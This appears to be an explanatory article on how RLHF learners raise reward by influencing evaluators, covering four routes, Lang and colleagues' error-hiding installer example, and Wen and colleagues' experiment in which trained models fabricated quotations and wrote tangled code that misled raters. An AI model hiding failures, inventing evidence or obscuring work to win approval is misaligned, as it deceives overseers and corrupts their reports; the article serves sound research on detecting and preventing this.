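# How learning systems gain reward by influencing their evaluators: four routes, the training that rewards them, and the remedies

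## How a learner's reward depends on its evaluator, and four ways to shift it

Developers train many AI systems, including most chatbots, partly on judgments of their output. A person picks the better of two answers, scores an answer out of ten, or taps a thumbs-up, and the training procedure turns these reactions into a number, the reward. It then adjusts the system to earn more reward. The approach suits tasks where good work is easy to recognise but hard to specify. Its built-in weakness is that the reward measures an evaluator's opinion of the work, which can rise without the work getting any better.

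The learner is the system in training, and its policy is its current way of behaving. The evaluator is the person or automated judge whose reactions become the reward. A learner can raise its score through the evaluator by four routes. It can make the evaluator think the outcome is better than it is (the belief route). It can lastingly change what the evaluator wants or values (the preference route). It can work through the evaluator's temporary condition, such as mood, fatigue or attention (the state route). It can also change who gives feedback, which outputs are judged, or how the judgments are recorded (the collection route).

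### From a judgment to a reward

Suppose a learner writes a report on the condition of a road bridge. The evaluator reads the report but does not visit the bridge, so she observes only part of the result. From that part she forms a belief about how good the report is, and then she gives it a mark. The mark also depends on her standing preferences, such as how much she cares about accuracy relative to readability, and on her state at the time, such as how tired she is. The developer's software records the mark, pools it with others and sends them to training.

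The best-known version of this arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy. The reward model is a second model that predicts the evaluators' judgments and scores the learner in their place, because people can't produce scores fast enough for the number that training needs.

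*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its learners controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. They spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of what the learner did. A reward model trained on their choices scored the rest. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers also train chatbots to imitate example answers and to solve problems where a program can check the result.

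To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices likely. The penalty for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is about 0.13 if the model scored the chosen output two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 if it scored it two points lower. Only differences between scores matter,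 so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

The 2017 system made some allowance for human error by assuming that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, so it never predicted a preference with more than 95% confidence, however large the gap in scores. When an evaluator called two clips equally good, the system counted half a vote for each, and it discarded pairs that she could not compare.

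In the last step, the learner trains against the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting model. The evaluators' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but any consistent bias in their judgments stays in the reward model. The learner can then earn reward from that bias thousands of times without a person checking its outputs.

### The score as a function of four things

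It helps to write the chain down. Let evaluator $i$ give a mark $m_i$, and let $R$ be the score that goes on record:

$$m_i = J(b_i, p_i, s_i), \qquad R = C(m_1, \dots, m_n;\, c)$$

Here $b_i$ is what the evaluator believes about the outcome, $p_i$ her standing preferences and $s_i$ her momentary state. The rule $c$ determines whom the developer asks, about which outputs, and how the marks are pooled. In short, $R = F(b, p, s, c)$, with one route for each argument. This notation is not standard and does not appear in the works cited here. The closest is in an appendix by Casper and colleagues, who write feedback as a function of what the evaluator sees, who the evaluator is and the context, with evaluators sampled from a population.

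Other papers make fewer distinctions. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) puts an evaluator's knowledge and exhaustion into one "human feedback state", and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) combines preferences, beliefs and emotions in a single variable. This is convenient for proofs but less useful for diagnosis, because information corrects a false belief but doesn't help a tired evaluator.

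The belief argument can go wrong even when the evaluator reasons perfectly from the evidence she is given. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this point about a reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule but assumes that the evidence is a fair sample. For example, an evaluator might think it equally likely that 10% or 50% of the claims in the bridge report are wrong. She checks five claims and all five hold up. If she had drawn them at random, she could now be 95% confident that the error rate is 10%. But if the learner picked them because they were sound, they are almost no evidence about the rest of the report, and she should still be at about 50%. The way an answer is presented can also affect beliefs. According to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the amount of detail in an answer and the confidence of its wording can change which view people take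 and how strongly they hold it.

People's preferences change all the time, often for good reasons, so judging a system's influence on them requires a baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences develop under a given system with how they would have developed under a reference policy, which in some settings means minimal intervention. The concern is large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system. Preferences can also shift for reasons unrelated to the learner, and Lambert lists how repetitive labelling changes labellers' preferences as an open question.

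A rater's state is temporary, unlike their preferences, so *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lets the Bradley-Terry probability depend on the rater's condition while rating.

The collection rule alone can reverse which actions a learner is taught to prefer, even when the evaluator and her opinions stay the same. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Actions of type B are worth 10, but she notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth 0. If she is asked for ratings, B wins with an average of 4. If she is asked which of the two is better, A wins 60% of the comparisons. It also matters whether the developer asks for feedback or waits for it. Metz and colleagues note that people who volunteer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are likely to have had a strong reaction, so their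 feedback does not represent everyone's.

### A report worth 4 that scores 7

Suppose the bridge report deserves 2 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 out of 10 for polish. The evaluator gives accuracy three quarters of the weight, so the report's true quality is $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 10 = 4$. "True quality" here means the mark the report would get from evaluators who knew the facts, kept the preferences they had before they met the learner, were rested, and were all consulted.

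In the belief route, the report includes a false claim that an engineer has confirmed its measurements. The evaluator now estimates the report's accuracy at 6, so the mark becomes $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 10 = 7$.

In the preference route, the learner has taught her to care more about presentation by giving her attractive reports for months. The weight she gives accuracy has dropped from 0.75 to 0.375. She knows the measurements are poor, but her mark is $0.375 \times 2 + 0.625 \times 10 = 7$.

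In the state route, the report opens with a joke and praise for the evaluator's last project. This puts her in a good mood, so she adds three points to whatever she reads, raising the report's score from 4 to 7.

In an example of the collection route, the developer uses a panel of five evaluators. Three care only about accuracy and give the report a 2, while two like polish and give it a 7, so the average is 4. The learner then arranges for its reports to go only to the two who like polish, which raises the average to 7 without changing anyone's mind.

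These points carry over into comparisons, though not always. If the marks are Bradley-Terry scores and a rival report is worth 5, the report wins 27% of the time at its true quality and 88% of the time at 7. But a good mood that lifts both reports by three points leaves the gap unchanged, so the report still wins only 27% of the time. In a side-by-side comparison, the state route helps only if the evaluator's condition favours one output over the other, as when a tired reader prefers whichever answer looks finished.

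### Telling the routes apart

All four stories end in the same recorded 7, so the score alone cannot separate them. Three questions can.

Does the score fall once the evaluator learns the full facts? If so, belief was doing the work.

Re-marking an unrelated, fixed item can help show whether an evaluator's preferences or her state has changed. Suppose she has always given a 7 to an old report on a tunnel, which has 8 for accuracy and 4 for polish. If she now gives it a different mark, a change that lasts after she rests points to her preferences, while one that fades points to her state.

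Has the average moved although no individual's judgment has? Then the learner has changed the collection.

| Route | Bridge report after full disclosure | Tunnel report, same day | Tunnel report, after rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Preference | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| State | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Collection | 7 | each member's mark unchanged | each member's mark unchanged |

The tests work only under certain conditions. Disclosure requires somebody who knows the facts, which is a problem for work that nobody can check. It may also annoy the evaluator and so affect her mood. The fixed item must earn different marks for different qualities. If the tunnel report had earned 6 for both accuracy and polish, she would mark it 6 however she weighted them, and the test would miss the shift in her preferences. The rest must last longer than the evaluator's state. The collection test works only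 if the developer has kept each person's marks as well as the average.

One behaviour can also use two routes. Suppose the learner pads the bridge report to forty pages. The evaluator misses some of the errors and scores accuracy at 4, which brings the mark to 5.5. She is also tired by then and leniently adds another 1.5 points, so the report gets its 7. If someone tells her about the errors, the mark drops to 5.5, and if she also rests, it drops to 4. In real cases the two effects will rarely add up so neatly, because tiredness also makes readers miss errors, and a rested reader may find them without help.

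### Exploiting, inducing, and incentives without intention

A learner can exploit a weakness its evaluator already has, or it can induce a change in her or in the evaluation process. If she never opens appendices, a learner that puts its bad measurements in an appendix is exploiting that habit. A learner that exhausts her by submitting forty pages is inducing a change in her. On the collection route, saving careless work for days when nobody samples it is exploiting, and getting a strict panel member removed is inducing.

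An evaluator's belief about a particular outcome is always new, so a case on the belief route counts as exploiting if the weakness behind that belief already existed. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from flat images. It learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it, and the evaluators could not tell the difference. This is exploiting, because the images already lacked the depth information the evaluators needed.

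The difference matters in practice. A second camera fixes the robot hand problem, and the evaluators are unharmed. But an evaluator whose preferences have shifted carries that shift into her next task, and perhaps into her judgments of other systems.

None of this requires the learner to want to deceive anyone. A route is incentivized when the behaviour that scores best under the training objective uses it. Suppose the learner writes ten drafts of the bridge report. Five contain the false sentence about the engineer and score 7, and five leave it out and score 4. A common form of reinforcement learning makes each draft more or less likely in proportion to its distance from the average score, which is 5.5 here, so the drafts with the sentence get a push of +1.5 and the others a push of −1.5. The calculation uses the scores and doesn't refer to the evaluator's mind or to whether the sentence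 is true.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define an instrumental goal similarly in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. They leave open what kind of reasoning this takes, remarking that "competence often precedes comprehension". *Constructive Alignment* likewise allows that systems may alter what people want "intentionally or as a byproduct of optimization".

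However, a learner can have an incentive to influence its evaluator and never learn to do so. If none of the ten drafts had contained the false sentence, the training step could not have reinforced it. Everitt and colleagues similarly caution that their causal diagrams can show that a system has no instrumental goal to influence something, but cannot show that it has one, because a possible influence may turn out to have no effect.

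### How earlier classifications divide the ground

Casper and colleagues group the problems of RLHF by the step where they arise, with an extra group for problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if the solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. The four routes do not correspond to these categories. For example, three of the problems concern belief, but only one of them is tractable. Evaluators may see only part of the outcome, which a developer can fix by showing them more. The two fundamental problems are that a model can mislead evaluators and that some tasks are too hard for people to judge. On the difficulty of judging, the survey cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

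The state route works through evaluators' limited time, attention and care. The survey classes these limits as tractable, but concedes that the case is marginal because such mistakes never vanish. It covers part of the collection route under the selection of evaluators and the sampling of data, and another part under power-seeking, where its example is a question-answering model that would gain by influencing people in order to avoid conversations on challenging topics. No heading covers a learner that lastingly changes what its evaluators want. The closest entry is about the difficulty of representing human preferences, which it says depend on context and change over time.

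Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by which part of the reward process the learner interferes with. In reward-function tampering, the learner changes the rule that turns situations into reward. It can do this directly in the program or through the feedback that trains the rule, and they call the second method feedback tampering. In input tampering, the learner leaves the rule unchanged but gives it false information.

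They illustrate both in a small grid. An agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards it for rocks by mistake. Visiting the user's square corrects the function. Two other squares switch the reward between −1 and +1, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The highest-scoring policy sets both rewards to +1 and collects both kinds of object. In the input version, the agent sees only a few nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its own view.

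If the evaluator is a person instead of a program, input tampering corresponds to the belief route, and reward-function tampering corresponds to the preference, state and collection routes. Changing a person's tastes or mood changes how they score outcomes, and an agent that walks around the user's square to avoid correction changes what feedback gets collected. As a possible everyday example, Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They also distinguish tampering from gaming a badly designed reward. This distinction resembles the one between inducing and exploiting, but only loosely, because they count input tampering as a kind of gaming.

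A newer survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), classifies reward hacking by what the learner exploits. Its four levels are surface features such as length and agreement, shortcuts hidden behind a correct-looking answer, the judge itself, and the surrounding tests, logs and tools. These levels locate the fault well but don't identify the mechanism behind it. For example, padding is a surface feature, but a developer who has traced a high score to padding still has to find out whether the evaluators were misinformed or just tired.

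## An installer that hides its error messages

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object comes from a 2017 project by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team responded by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the single camera angle, which let the hand earn approval without learning the fine motor skills that grasping takes.

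The team could use the white lines because it knew what its evaluators were missing. That is harder to know when a learner's work fills thousands of lines of logs or takes place on websites the user never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of an evaluator who sees only part of what a learner does, and worked out which behaviour her feedback rewards.

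### What the log leaves out

In their main example, the learner works in a terminal, where its task is to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The learner sees everything that happens, but the evaluator sees only a log. The learner can discard a command's error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to it. The log then shows an installation if it succeeds but nothing if it fails.

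A log that shows only the driver installation therefore means that the learner either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

Let $s$ be the full sequence of states in a run and $O(s)$ the log it produces. The return $G(s)$ is the total reward the run deserves by the evaluator's own standards. After seeing a log $o$, she gives each possible run a probability, $B(s \mid o)$. Her estimate of the return is the average over the runs she considers possible:

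$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

She can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

When she compares two logs, her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the score. The training software treats her choices as if she had seen both runs in full. It uses how often she prefers one run to another to recover the scores behind her choices, which are $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. More data doesn't help, because a reward model fitted to infinitely many comparisons would be a perfect model of how good each run looks.

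The developer wants a policy $\pi$ with a high average true return, $J(\pi)$, but RLHF maximizes the average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. So does direct preference optimization, which trains the learner on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The price of a hidden failure

In the paper's appendix, installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, and a hidden failure costs $5 + r$, where $r$ measures how much the evaluator minds the concealment. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. Such a log then looks to her as if it is worth

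$$(1 - p_{\text{hide}}) \times 1 + p_{\text{hide}} \times (-4 - r) = 1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$$

A failure that shows up in the log is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding it looks better as long as $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r) > -4$, which gives

$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

If $r = 1$, hiding stops increasing reward only when she is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. If $r = 5$, the threshold falls to 50%. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the threshold, because a success produces the same log whether or not errors are hidden.

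Suppose $r = 1$ and CUDA installs successfully half the time. The three sensible policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value, $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$ | Apparent value, $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks best, although it is worth half a point less than logging them. At 90%, logging them looks best, so RLHF learns the right policy.

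More suspicion does not always help, though. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the learner should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, because trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5. But an evaluator with 90% suspicion values the drivers-only log at −4.4, which is lower than her value for a log that shows CUDA failing. RLHF therefore teaches the learner to attempt an installation that will probably fail. If the evaluator becomes more trusting, the learner goes back to hiding errors. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of $p_{\text{hide}}$ leads RLHF to the policy she would want.

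### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name these two failures and define each relative to a reference policy, which they take to be the truly optimal one. Bars denote averages over the runs a policy produces.

- A policy exhibits *deceptive inflation* if it raises the evaluator's average overestimation, $\bar{E}^+$, and also looks better to her, so that $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.
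- A policy exhibits *overjustification* if it lowers her average underestimation, $\bar{E}^-$, at the expense of true performance, so that $J$ is lower.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave household examples of deceptive inflation and overjustification in his interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who wants to go out and play engages in deceptive inflation by sweeping the dirt under the couch. Overjustification is when the child keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, can see that cleaning is under way. Emmons sees overjustification less as a new danger than as a drawback of caution, since an evaluator who refuses to trust blindly has to put up with some proof.

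Neither definition requires intent. Emmons says a learner can arrive at deceptive inflation by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator's mind.

The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that looks best to the evaluator but is not truly optimal with a truly optimal policy that does not look best. Relative to the optimal policy, the best-looking policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

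The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For any run, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent return minus true return. Averaged over a policy's runs, this becomes

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The right-hand side is larger for the best-looking policy than for the optimal one, because the best-looking policy looks better and is actually worse. The left-hand side must be larger too, so overestimation must be higher or underestimation lower. In the table, at 50% suspicion, hiding errors looks 1 point better than logging them but is half a point worse. These add up to 1.5 points, which is the average overestimation that hiding errors causes.

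Determinism matters at an earlier step, where we infer $G_{\text{obs}}$ from the evaluator's choice rates. If the same run could produce different logs, those rates would be averages over several logs, and we could no longer infer $G_{\text{obs}}$ from them.

The theorem describes the behaviour that the training objective favours, which a learner might never discover, but some do. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when they rewarded small language models only for the outcome of a search task, the models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to nearly 100%.

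A learner can also go wrong without ever looking better than it is. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best action looks identical to a terrible one, so the evaluator underestimates it and the learner chooses a mediocre action instead. That action is also slightly better than it looks.

### When success is silent

A second installation example reverses what the log shows. The learner installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log records only errors by default, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The learner can prove the installation worked by adding a `--verbose` flag, but the evaluator would rather not read the long log this produces.

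The paper's formulas imply that installing NumPy adds 5 points, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and a verbose log subtracts $r$. Again let $r = 1$ and the chance of success be one half. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly. But if the evaluator assigns more than a 30% chance that silence means success, the learner earns more reward by skipping NumPy, because it gets partial credit for the silence without risking a visible error. Below 30%, it installs NumPy with the verbose flag. The quiet installation never looks best to the evaluator, whatever chance it assigns, because skipping NumPy produces the same silence more reliably.

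Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds for both examples by training reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices and computing the best policy for each model. The driver results matched the theory exactly, and the NumPy results matched it in all but four cases. This confirms the algebra, but the check involved no human evaluators.

### Modelling what the evaluator cannot see

If the software misreads the evaluator's feedback, one remedy is to teach it what she believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain the idea with the robot hand. If an evaluator approves of a clip in which the hand is only in front of a ball, and the developer knows she thinks it is holding the ball, the developer can treat her approval as approval of grasping and train the learner to grasp.

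Lang and colleagues tested a version of this on their two installation examples. They fitted an adapted reward model so that its returns, averaged over the evaluator's beliefs, explained her choices, rather than requiring the returns to explain them directly. They gave the model the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. The adapted version found the optimal policy in three of the four test settings, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

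It failed in a driver setting with a 50% chance of success and $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.5$, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the learner suppressed errors. The evaluator can judge that log but not the two ways of producing it, so her feedback determines only the average value of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

For example, suppose she thinks they are equally likely. Success is actually worth 10 points, whether errors are suppressed or logged normally. But she would make the same choices if it were worth 11 with suppressed errors and 9 with normal logging, so her feedback can't rule those values out. Under those values, hiding errors is the better policy, by 3.5 points to 3, even though the reward model has correctly learned that hidden failures are bad.

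In general, the set of return functions that fit all her choices is

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The constant $c$ does not affect the choice of policy. Lang and colleagues call the term $G'$ the ambiguity. It covers every change to the returns that averages to zero under her beliefs for every log ($\ker \mathbf{B}$) and that could come from rewards attached to individual states ($\operatorname{im} \Gamma$).

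In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears. The evaluator cannot tell a quiet success from a skipped installation, but her judgments of other logs reveal the value of the skipped installation, so the value of the quiet success can be worked out from the average of the two. In the remaining driver setting, where CUDA rarely installs, the adapted model found the right policy although the ambiguity remained, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. The theory therefore explains two of the three successes.

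The remedy also needs $B$, which nobody knows for a real person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. But people don't assign probabilities to complete sequences of computer states, so Lang and Forré suggest modelling beliefs about broader features of a run, such as whether the program works. They also show that the model of her beliefs need not be exact, as long as it "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but have not yet tried it.

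The alternative is to show the evaluator more, as with the white lines, or to give her help from critics and debate.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows the learner's policy exactly, understands the environment and reasons by Bayes' rule would not be fooled on average, so $J_{\text{obs}} = J$. In the driver example, she would know that a learner that always tries CUDA and hides its errors leaves a drivers-only log only when the CUDA installation has failed. She would set $p_{\text{hide}}$ to 1 and correctly value the policy at 3 points.

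Real evaluators are not in this position, partly because they give their feedback before training has produced the final policy. Filan points out that their beliefs would have to match a learner that those beliefs help to create. The learner has reason to overjustify if the evaluator expects deception, and to deceive if she expects honesty. Good reasoning also can't fully replace evidence. In Emmons's example, a robot works in a room without a camera. The evaluator may have sensible expectations about what it usually does there, but she can't tell what it did this time.

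The model also assumes that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that their choices, including their mistakes, follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way. They argue that the assumption is optimistic, because it lets the software infer from the rate of mistakes how much better one option is than another. They expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad, but this is their judgment and not part of the theorem.

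One of their examples supports it without the assumption. A learner has three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Action $c$ is the best, but it occasionally leads to $a$'s outcome by accident. The evaluator can't tell $b$'s outcome from $c$'s usual one, so the reward model gives both the same score. If that score is higher than $a$'s, the learner chooses $b$, which is certain to earn it. If it is lower, the learner chooses $a$. The evaluator therefore can't make the learner prefer $c$, however she makes her comparisons.

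This example also suggests why the problem extends beyond missing logs. Emmons notes that a fact is effectively hidden from an evaluator who lacks the time or ability to work it out. Experiments with time-limited raters test that case directly.

### Beliefs about what a learner can do

In Lang and colleagues' model, $B$ never changes. The learner finds out which logs the evaluator reads too generously and produces those, so it exploits her beliefs without altering how she forms them. Testing whether a learner could also change how she interprets what she sees would require experiments on people.

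Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that this can happen in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Every clip showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third watched no video.

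The group that saw the crashes preferred cautious driving more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). Both groups judged clips from the same set, so the difference presumably came from what they thought the car would do if it tried to drive that way. The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. Of the 259 people recruited, 46 per group remained after attention checks and balancing, and the analysis counted only answers given with extreme confidence.

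This experiment shows that an impression of a system's ability can carry over into judgments of its later behaviour. A learner could therefore gain from making a good first impression, but the experiment does not show that any learner has done so, because the researchers chose the videos and no learner trained on the answers.

Labellers' wrong beliefs about an agent's ability can also lead to worse policies without any deception. Dandekar and colleagues simulated labellers who judged an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, labellers who assumed it would move perfectly taught it to walk too close to the edge. Its average return was −8.45, compared with −7.36 when the labellers knew how unreliable it was. The researchers suggest telling labellers about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them how its latest version behaves. This would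 also bring labellers a little closer to the evaluator who knows the policy and so cannot be fooled on average.

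## A disputed experiment on persuading raters who are short of time

An evaluator who has all the evidence can still miss an error if she lacks the time to look for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training would lead a model to benefit from this. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each output. People accepted wrong outputs far more often after the models were trained than before. A reanalysis in 2026 found that in the reading task the model had rarely received enough of the text to answer the questions, and the reward model had received none of it.

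### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take most people around 15 minutes to read. The learner chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

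Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. The task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on earlier answers and arguments. The general one learned from ChatBotArena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the team observed how its raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as different raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

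Training never used the raters' verdicts on the final outputs, so the learner could mislead these raters only if habits it learned from an automatic reward also worked on people.

For reading, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which, for 250 questions per task. They were paid more for correct verdicts. The team first hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who were careless or agreed with everything, so the remaining raters were probably better than average.

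### More approval without more correct work

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but the raters' verdicts did.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

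The last column, the false positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, raters judging the trained model did worse than chance.

A rater can make two kinds of error: approving a wrong output or rejecting a right one. The two shares add up to the error rate, and the first minus the second equals approval minus correctness. If correctness stayed level, the increase in wrongly approved outputs is therefore

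$$\Delta_{\text{wrongly approved}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{error}} + \Delta_{\text{approval}}\right)$$

For programming, this gives about 14.4 points, the whole increase in errors. It also accounts for the whole increase in reading with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, it gives only 10.8 of the 15.6-point increase in reading errors, so nearly a third of the additional errors were rejections of correct answers, which earn the learner no reward. In that set-up, training seems to have made the arguments more confusing as well as more convincing.

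The raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

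The raters' comments help explain what changed. The reading model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its inventions were more convincing. In a question about open-access publishing, for example, it supported a wrong answer with a fabricated quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's reasoning errors were also harder to spot, and it kept to one conclusion, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

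After training, the programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow it relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let the rater easily find the mistake. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

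All of this exploits habits the raters already had. The experiment does not test whether the learner changed how the raters would judge other work.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). When they reran the reading task with the original code and the general reward model, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

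They traced this to the code that prepared the text, which cut the learner's input to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, and it rated 86–88% of them insufficient. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the learner's argument, but none of the story.

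So the learner usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, which meant that training could improve only how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also replaced the original experiment's Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the learner give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward now rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%.

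To find out which change made the difference, they kept the newer model and the new answer format but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the learner needed the story to become accurate. But the reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which this test does not support. The newer model or the new format must have helped prevent it, but they did not test the two separately.

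Their definition is also narrow. If reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the learner is still earning reward for something other than being right. Wen and colleagues originally reported a similar result, in which approval rose without a rise in correctness.

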